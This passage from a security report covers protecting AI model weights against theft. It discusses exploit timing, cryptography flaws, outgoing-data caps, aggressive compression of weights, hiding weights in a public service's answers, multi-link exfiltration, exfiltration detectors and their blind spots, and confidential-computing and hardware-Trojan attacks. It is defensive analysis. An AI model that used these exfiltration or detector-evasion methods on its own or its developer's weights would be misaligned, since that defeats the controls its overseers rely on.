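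For a few small components, defenders can go further and prove that the code does what its specification requires. A separate program checks each logical step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code had fewer than 10,000 lines, and the proof took many years of work. Models that can prove new theorems should greatly reduce that work. The natural candidates in a development environment are the small programs that everything else depends on, such as the one that controls who may read the weights.

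A proof guarantees only what its specification states, and only if its assumptions hold. If the specification leaves out timing, for example, a proven program can still leak secrets through a side channel. Proofs also usually assume that the hardware works correctly, which can be false if an attacker has tampered with the chip.

The security engineer Rescorla judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. This seems right for the internet as a whole, where millions of organisations are slow to install fixes. A leading AI developer is in a better position than most, because it controls much of its own code and has plenty of money and computing power. Whether it benefits from AI that can hack depends largely on how quickly it fixes the vulnerabilities its models find.

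### The race between a fix and its installation

A software fix protects a machine only once someone installs it. Until then, publishing the fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw. This used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

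Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much faster models could turn software fixes into exploits. They gave each model recent fixes and, for each one, asked it first to trigger the flaw, causing a crash, and then to build a working exploit.

| Software | Fixes tested | Mythos Preview: crashes | Mythos Preview: working exploits | Claude Opus 4.8: working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
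| The Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so a fix is visible before ordinary users receive it. For the flaws in the test, the median gap was 19 days. In an organisation that uses one of Microsoft's faster update systems, Windows updates typically take a week to reach 90% of machines, and some machines restart only on day 11.

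The exploits would not have been enough for a complete attack. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine separately from the full browser, and the Windows exploits worked only if the attacker could already run code on the machine. An intruder would still have to find targets, deliver the exploits and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was often the slowest step, and defenders had relied on that delay.

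The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested this on a much larger scale. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. NSA's *News & Highlights* lists an advisory from the same day recommending the fixes. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and site owners feared that attackers with AI would move faster than they could. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget.

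By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. This is mildly encouraging, because the owners of many important sites had reacted in time. It is still weak evidence about states, which would have reason to break into a few valuable targets quietly and leave the decoys alone.

Fast updates are particularly hard for AI developers because some fixes require a restart, which can interrupt a training run. If a developer waits three weeks for a convenient moment, and an attacker needs only a day to build an exploit, the cluster is exposed for about 20 days. The developer can shorten that period by designing training runs that let it update a few machines at a time. Otherwise, it has to assume that an intruder may get into some machines, and so limit how far the intruder could go.

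### The encryption warning of December 2026

AI may also weaken the cryptography on which computer security depends. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. It told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, the agency also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

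Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them. The companies are keeping their methods secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, but that he too saw no immediate threat.

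Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected, but there are two inconclusive clues. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, mentions elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects a large share of internet traffic and which experts already expected quantum computers to threaten. OpenAI and Anthropic say the new standards rest on different mathematics, which suggests the weaknesses are in the older methods they replace.

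Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a different result, a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers found that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Moving to the new standards therefore still makes sense, but an organisation may regret installing them in a way that is hard to change. The NSA advises designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

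Weakened cryptography could harm an AI developer by letting attackers forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that a login or a software update is genuine. An attacker who could forge them would have something like Storm-0558's master key without stealing it. Developers can prevent this by changing the signature method before such attacks become practical, except in equipment whose checks are built permanently into the hardware. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that their owners cannot fix straight away, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

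The second danger is that someone reads encrypted traffic. When two computers connect, they typically use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with that key. Someone who records the exchange and later breaks the public-key method can recover the secret key and read the data. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Upgrading the connection protects only traffic sent afterwards.

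This is a concern for training runs that span several sites, because the links between data centres can carry checkpoints and other data that could tell an eavesdropper about the model. The volume of traffic gives some protection, since a link that runs at one terabit per second carries about 10.8 petabytes a day, which would be very expensive to record and keep. But a checkpoint the size of Kimi K3 would cross the same link in about 12 seconds, so an eavesdropper who knew when to record would need far less storage. Operators can also install secret keys by hand at both ends of a private link, so that breaking a public-key method would not expose the traffic.

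Recorded weights also lose value, since a model will probably be obsolete if its checkpoint takes five years to decrypt. Emails and research notes take up much less space, and some of their contents stay useful for longer, such as personal details that an intelligence service could use to put pressure on an employee. Recording traffic now and reading it later is therefore probably a greater threat to a company's staff and algorithmic secrets than to its weights, unless decryption becomes practical soon.

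OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. US federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most valuable systems, although new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). A developer that upgrades early will still exchange data with suppliers and customers that have not upgraded.

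Until the migration is complete, the discoveries are among the most valuable things OpenAI and Anthropic hold. CBS News points out that hackers might steal any code-breaking method an AI company finds. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But a mathematical method may fit in a few pages, and an intelligence service that stole one would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

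## Can isolation and limits on outgoing data stop the theft of weights?

A developer that cannot keep every intruder out can still try to stop them from taking the weights. It can keep the weights in a weight enclave, a separately isolated part of its network, and connect the enclave to everything else through a link too slow to carry a full copy in a useful time. The link can still carry the answers, test scores and short programs that people need from the model, because these are far smaller than the weights. This can work even if nobody notices the intruder.

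The limit is much stronger when it is built into hardware, because an intruder who controls the enclave's computers can switch off a software limit but can't make a slow cable carry data faster. For SL4 and above, RAND (2024) recommends hardware limits on every network connection between the stored weights and the outside world.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the link. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, so copying it at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second takes about 185 days. The developer has that long to find the intruder, and may have replaced the model by then. RAND estimates that a researcher reads at most about 100 bits per second, so the same link could supply results to 10,000 people reading continuously.

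The thief can cut the 185 days to about 12 by compressing the weights sixteenfold before sending them. The developer may also need a higher cap on outgoing data. If the enclave must send out a million tokens per second at two bytes each, the cap has to be at least 16 megabits per second, and at that rate the compressed copy takes about 17 hours to send.

These times are minimums, because they assume the thief uses the link's full capacity. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to avoid crowding out normal traffic, would need about a week instead of 17 hours.

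### How strict are RAND's limits?

RAND gives example limits for its three highest security levels, but says more research is needed to set them accurately. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights could together send out less than 1% of the weights' size in data per year. At SL4, all connections together could carry 5% of the weights' size per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes could leave the isolated network each month by any route, including drives and paper. The table applies these limits to the two-terabyte model.

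| Limit on outgoing data | Average speed, megabits per second | Time for a full copy | Time for a copy compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million tokens per second | 16 | 12 days | 17 hours |
| One megabit per second | 1 | 185 days | 12 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 0.15 | 3 years 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights per year (SL4) | 0.025 | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the weights per year (SL3, one type of access) | 0.005 | 100 years | 6 years 3 months |

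For a model of this size, the SL5 example allows six times as much outgoing data as the SL4 example, because the SL5 limit is fixed regardless of the size of the weights. But at SL5 several people would have to approve each outgoing transfer, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare, so a thief could not simply use up the allowance.

The SL4 limit would allow about 1,600 tokens per second. That is plenty for a research team that mostly wants test results, but it would support only 32 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each.

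RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte per month, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five to six weeks with sixteenfold compression. Together, the 50 allowances are 60 times RAND's 1% limit for a model of that size, so a developer could not adopt both examples unchanged.

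### How small can a thief make a model?

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work immediately and run fast. A thief can compress a model until it barely works and repair it after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller a thief could therefore make a model.

They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To repair the model, they rebuilt approximate weights and trained them further on ordinary text. They compared the results with those of AQLM, an existing compression method designed for running models. The comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

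| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score with repair | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 percentage points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The study's headline figure of sixteenfold compression comes from this result, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The repair used one billion tokens, around 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the model's ability.

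The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. At the two milder settings, the new method was about as good as AQLM. Brown and colleagues repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, which may explain part of the loss. Still, the study does not show that a thief could compress even a 7-billion-parameter model sixteenfold without serious damage. A multiple-choice test may also miss damage to harder skills, such as carrying out a long programming task.

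Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a thief might shrink Meta's Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked, so the figure needs further testing before it is used to set a cap on outgoing data.

All these compression factors are relative to 16-bit weights, but Kimi K3's published file already uses about four bits for most weights. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would therefore shrink it only about fourfold, to roughly 0.4 terabytes, which would take 37 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

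RAND had already advised developers to assume that a thief would take at most four bits of each weight, and to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND suggests that stealing even a quarter of such a model might be enough to obtain dangerous abilities. If so, and if sixteenfold compression also worked, the 12 days in the example would fall to three.

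### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it might take to steal a model's weights through a public AI service. In their scenario, the thief has already broken into the servers, but the developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only normal answers. So the thief hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the thief controls. The estimate is the size of the compressed model divided by the amount of hidden data that leaves each day.

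The calculation assumes a GPT-4-sized model of 3.6 terabytes, compressed 32-fold to about half a bit per weight. It also assumes up to 200,000 accounts and answers in which hidden weights make up a tenth of the data. The table shows the results.

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
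| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

The kind of output matters as much as the compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about fiftyfold. As one remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that produce images or speech. The language model then only has to send out text, so the developer can set its cap for text alone.

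Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With text alone, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.3% to 83%. With images, the chance would be 89% even without compression. The calculation probably overstates the thief's chances, because it assumes that the daily risk stays the same however much the thief sends. It also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the developer's servers, which the developer might notice.

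### Making the weights themselves harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. The first trains the model so that its weights resemble one another less, which makes them harder to compress. It made compression only 3% to 10% less effective, which would add about a day to a 12-day theft.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. But a thief can undo much of this with standard mathematics. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer of a model with little extra training. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so this defence might still slow a thief down.

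They were most hopeful about a watermark, a hidden record in the weights of when and where the developer made that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. But they used about 800 times as much text to repair the smaller compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark doesn't prevent theft. It could help a developer trace weights that appear online, but not weights that an intelligence service runs in secret.

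### The SL5 Task Force's network

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies, has included a cap on outgoing data in a complete network design. In its draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues place the development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. Weight enclaves inside that network contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. A thief who copied weights out of an enclave would still have to get them across the air gap.

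Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. This removes one of an intruder's easiest options, running a small program that reads the weights. It would also change the way many researchers work, since they often edit an experiment and rerun it within minutes. They could still do this with less sensitive models on the wider network, where AI models could also run experiments in confined machines.

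The hardware cap is there in case all the other measures fail. It mainly assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the developer needs other controls. The draft leaves the speed of the link as one of its open questions.

It does suggest ways to keep outputs small. A developer could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, send out only summaries of experiments, or delete the long reasoning text that many models write before an answer. The developer's strongest model could also write a short plan for an experiment that weaker models outside would carry out. These measures save bandwidth, but each one puts more software in the enclave or gives researchers less to look at.

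The wider network can span several sites. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the data. This protection would fail if both devices relied on the same weak mathematics, which is a realistic concern after the NSA's warning of December 2026.

### Why training across several sites may not fit

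The rules for enclaves are stricter than those for the wider network. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly to each other. When a transfer is too large for the capped link, staff have to carry the data on encrypted drives.

Limiting outgoing data conflicts with the usual way of training one model at several sites. Groups of chips work on different batches of data and then combine their proposed changes to the weights, often every few seconds. A full set of changes can be about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange for the two-terabyte model would take half a year.

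A link fast enough to solve this problem would also remove the protection, because it could carry the whole model out within seconds. The developer would then need a reliable way to tell training traffic from stolen weights, and an intruder who controlled the chips could make the two look very similar.

Drives can carry a lot of data between sites, but couriers can't deliver them often enough to share the results of every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the chips complete 8,640 steps in a day, while a courier might make one delivery. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange changes to the model once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, and work on their own for much of the day. They call this speculative and say that training across several sites may prove infeasible under their rules.

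A developer that followed the draft might therefore have to train each model at one very large site, even if it now spreads training over several. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence on whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough, which might allow them to relax the rule. The answer affects where companies build, and, as IAPS points out, including security features in a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later.

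### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a special building at SL5 that would only run finished models. This avoids the problem of distributed training.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as specified, as researchers did for the seL4 operating system core.

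A diode on an outgoing link stops an outsider from sending commands in through it. It can't stop a thief inside from hiding weights in the outgoing answers, which the building must send to be useful. The design therefore also depends on making it very hard to run unauthorised code inside.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) listed the steps that an AI data centre performs, then removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and very few staff on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young think that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre achieves much less.

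Such a building might suit an intelligence analyst who can wait an hour for a report, but it would not suit a programmer who needs an answer in seconds or a company that changes its software every week. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that its restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre today, although in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The new design gives up most of what made SL5 difficult, which helps reconcile the two statements. RAND's next step is detailed design and a prototype, so nobody can yet measure how well the centre would resist an attack or how much it would slow its users.

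### What the experts disagree about

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND did not take a side, name the experts or describe tests that might settle the question.

The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on how the model is used. A cap of 1 megabit per second could delay the theft of an unreleased model for weeks or months, and would barely hinder a few hundred researchers who mainly need test results. But if the same model served millions of customers, any cap low enough to delay a theft usefully would be too low to carry its responses. Experts who had different systems in mind could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

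AI agents may strengthen the sceptics' case even for internal research. People read slowly, but 10,000 agents each writing 100 tokens per second produce a million tokens per second, which requires the 16-megabit link in the earlier example. The developer could keep the agents' work inside the enclave, but the draft standard forbids unsigned code there, and much of agents' work is writing and running new code.

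Supporters need only show that a cap slows theft. If a cap makes a theft take weeks instead of minutes, the thief must stay hidden for much longer, and the developer has time to restart machines, replace passwords and search for implants. This delay helps less against a state, because groups such as Volt Typhoon have kept their access for years. A developer facing OC5 operations would therefore want a cap so strict that the model is obsolete before the copy is complete.

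### How weights could still get out

A cap on outgoing data protects only the copies of the weights kept behind it. Backups and old checkpoints stored elsewhere are risks, but the largest risk is probably the public service. A company that sells access to its best model has to run it on many servers with fast connections, and the draft standard's network has no public systems. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer could keep offering inference at SL5.

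The enclave would therefore be most useful before a model's release, or for models that a company never releases. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose best models might be worth more used internally than sold. A company that earns most of its money by selling its newest model is protected for a much shorter time.

A thief can also get around a cap on each link by using several links at once. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each. The 12-day theft of the compressed copy would then take about 28 hours. The developer therefore has to set one limit for all copies together, and include less obvious connections such as the management network.

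Someone could also bypass the network by carrying the weights out, since a two-terabyte model fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. For its isolated SL5 network, RAND would generally allow data to leave only on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and suggests optical discs. The limit for a two-terabyte model would be 20 gigabytes per disc, but a copy compressed sixteenfold would still fit on seven discs. The SL5 Task Force's design needs much larger drives because staff use them to move whole models between enclaves. It therefore depends more on encryption, guards and rules against handling the weights alone.

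Some dangerous models may be too small to protect this way. A model with 30 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 15 gigabytes and could be sent over a 1-megabit-per-second link in about 33 hours. RAND accepts that limits on outgoing data may stop being practical if models this small gain abilities that must not spread.

Where outputs have to be large, a developer can check them for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that comparing answers with a trusted second run could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. But *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that some very slow leaks escape such checks. These leaks may be too slow to steal a whole model, though they could still carry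 a password or a few lines of secret code.

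## Can the chips, suppliers and buildings be trusted?

Encryption and caps on outgoing data work only if the equipment that implements them does what its maker says. A developer can encrypt weights on a drive or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before calculating with them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment can copy them. Engineers developed confidential computing to close this gap by having the hardware protect data even from the machine's administrators.

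### How a chip protects weights in use

The protection starts with a root of trust, a small part of the chip containing a key that nobody outside the chip should be able to read. The chip keeps the program and its data in isolated memory that no other software on the machine can read, not even the operating system. It encrypts what it sends to other chips. In a process called attestation, the chip proves what code it is running by measuring the software as it loads and signing the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

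A developer can encrypt its stored weights and release the decryption key only to a chip whose signed report matches an approved program. An intruder who steals an administrator's password could still copy the encrypted file but could not use it.

Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips offer most of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in confidential mode they encrypt their links to one another and to the host processor, the general-purpose chip that manages each server, and release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. Encrypting these links is valuable because, in an experiment cited in *CloakLM*, someone who could only observe the traffic between a host processor and an AI chip reconstructed a neural network exactly.

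The weights still sit unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory. The hardware stops unauthorised software from reading them, but *CloakLM* warns that someone could recover them by physically probing the memory. It also says that confidential computing adds a delay of 10% to 20% and that most companies run their models without it.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft for SL5 sets a higher standard, calling for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host processor, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's confidential computing, and because commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

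They also found that current products do not stop an intruder from combining approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the AI chip check the order of operations without relying on the host processor. A developer could instead check a few large programs as a whole and allow the chip to run only those. This needs no help from the chip maker, but it makes the developer's software harder to write.

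### Breaking the protection with cheap equipment

Since autumn 2025, academic researchers have published four attacks that defeat confidential computing with a small device fitted to a server's memory. The attacker also needs control of the server's ordinary software, which a dishonest data-centre operator would have.

The equipment is cheap. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM device costs $50 (*Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*) and the WireTap device under $1,000 (*WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). The setup in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also cost less than $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The parts for the newest device, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), cost $159.

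| Attack | Published | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel servers and broke AMD's protection, on the older DDR4 type of memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with newer DDR5 memory, took secret keys from AMD servers, and passed Nvidia's attestation without using its protection |
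| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Took control of protected memory on Intel servers with DDR5 and forged attestation, with more limited effects on AMD |

The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result for AI developers. An attacker who extracts a key from their own Intel server can, without entering the developer's building, sign a report that describes any other machine as genuine and fully protected. A developer that trusted the report would then send the attacker the key that decrypts its model weights.

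Nvidia's protection failed partly because of the dependence that Thiergart and colleagues criticise. Chuang and colleagues first broke the attestation of the Intel host processor, then presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. This worked because Nvidia's chips did not tie their reports to a particular protected machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

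Most of these attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server processors. Intel's early memory encryption for personal computers protected only a few hundred megabytes and encrypted the same data differently each time. Servers have to protect up to a terabyte or more, so their makers chose a faster method that always turns the same data in the same place in memory into the same encrypted text. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to this choice and concludes that only new hardware can fix it. DDRop instead exploits the fact that the processor cannot check whether the data in its memory is up to date, so a new processor would have to fix both weaknesses.

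The chipmakers mostly answered that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to costs, and Nvidia said physical controls reduced the risk to its chips. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD said that DDRop was also out of scope because it needs physical access. Intel had recommended a stronger memory mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge attestation in that mode.

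The makers' position is reasonable for a customer that owns a guarded building, but much less helpful to one that bought confidential computing because it did not trust the building's operator.

Some recent attacks need only software, not physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud operator read and change protected memory on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued updates to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret from an older AMD server chip. That is harder to repair because an update cannot replace a secret that is part of the chip.

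### Is it still the right next step?

RAND's experts named confidential computing as the strategic next step in 2024, when its limits against physical attack were already known. One argument for it is that companies already encrypted stored data and network traffic, so weights in use were the obvious remaining gap. It also means a developer has to trust far fewer people and much less software. An attacker has to defeat the chip, the approved program or the system that hands out keys, when otherwise a flaw in the operating system or a bribed cloud administrator might be enough to expose the weights.

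Experts consulted more recently agree. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists which work on AI security mattered most. They ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both this study and RAND's 2024 report, so the two are not fully independent. But the ranking came from the people consulted, and it was published nine months after TEE.fail.

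RAND's judgement still seems right for a developer that runs its own guarded data centre and knows which chips it has bought. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation only from listed processors in secure places. A key stolen from another machine would then be useless, and a thief would have to get a device into the developer's building. That would stop many OC4 operations, because the groups behind them prefer to work remotely.

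The list matters because ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

Confidential computing is much weaker against an OC5 operation. RAND's experts gave such an operation more than an 80% chance of getting past locks and badges at an average technology company, and the attacker might have a technician's help. A developer facing such an attacker should treat confidential computing as one useful layer of defence that may fail.

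### Tampering before delivery

A state can also change the hardware before the developer receives it. The best evidence of tampering at the design stage comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its products so they could read customers' messages, according to agency histories that the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained in 2020.

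There is less public evidence of tampering in a factory. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly shown such a board. Israel's exploding pagers prove that a state can make rigged devices and sell them to its target, although those devices were far simpler than an AI server.

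Tampering during shipping is well documented. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Snowden describes staff intercepting deliveries of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on to the targets.

A state can also wait until the equipment is in use and send a malicious firmware update, much as the SolarWinds intruders did with ordinary software. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. This stops an intruder who controls the server, but not one who has the manufacturer's signing key or can make the manufacturer cooperate. In 2023 criminals published firmware signing keys they had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker.

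IAPS considers Chinese components especially risky for Western data centres and wants governments to find out where the data centres depend on them. Its concern extends to cables, cooling and power equipment, which a company might check less carefully than its chips. Chinese developers have the same problem with American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical evidence. The regulator's question was still reasonable, given what happened at Crypto AG and to the packages the NSA intercepted.

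### What a test can miss

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host processor cannot read isolated memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They help find defective or counterfeit chips, but a chip could pass all of them and still contain an extra circuit.

Testing a small random sample of chips is also likely to miss an attacker who tampers with only a few. A server with eight AI chips can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so an attacker might need to alter only those eight. If the developer buys 100,000 chips and tests 1,000 at random, using a test that always detects tampering, the chance that the sample includes none of the eight is 0.99^8, or about 92%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the developer would have to test about 31,000 chips.

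If the attacker changed the design itself, every chip would contain the alteration, so the sample size would not matter. But the developer would have no clean chip to compare them with.

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a device's circuits, that hid pieces of a model's weights in normal Wi-Fi transmissions. A nearby device collected the pieces. The Trojan raised the use of the compromised device's logic circuits from 31% to 32% and caused no noticeable loss of quality for the intended receiver of the Wi-Fi signal.

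The demonstration was very small. It used two hobbyist-sized radio boards, and the first had no room for an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The largest model, at about 22 megabytes, leaked in just under two hours. At the same speed, Kimi K3's published weights would take about 16 years. AI servers also don't normally communicate by Wi-Fi, and the draft SL5 standard bans wireless equipment from protected areas.

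A Trojan in a data centre would be more dangerous if it leaked an encryption key. A typical key is only 32 bytes, which the same device could send in about a hundredth of a second. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but could get them separately, perhaps from a badly protected backup.

Barbaza and colleagues also explain why a buyer would struggle to find such a circuit. Taking a chip apart layer by layer is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. Comparing power use or radio emissions requires a chip known to be clean, and tracing the flow of data through the circuits requires the maker's design files, which buyers do not have. One AI-based detector can recognise this kind of hidden signal, but it may miss new kinds.

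### What inspection, diverse suppliers and tamper protection add

Inspection is best at detecting changes made after a chip leaves the factory. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. These checks could reveal a component added to a circuit board, as in Bloomberg's disputed story, but would be much less likely to reveal a few altered transistors among billions.

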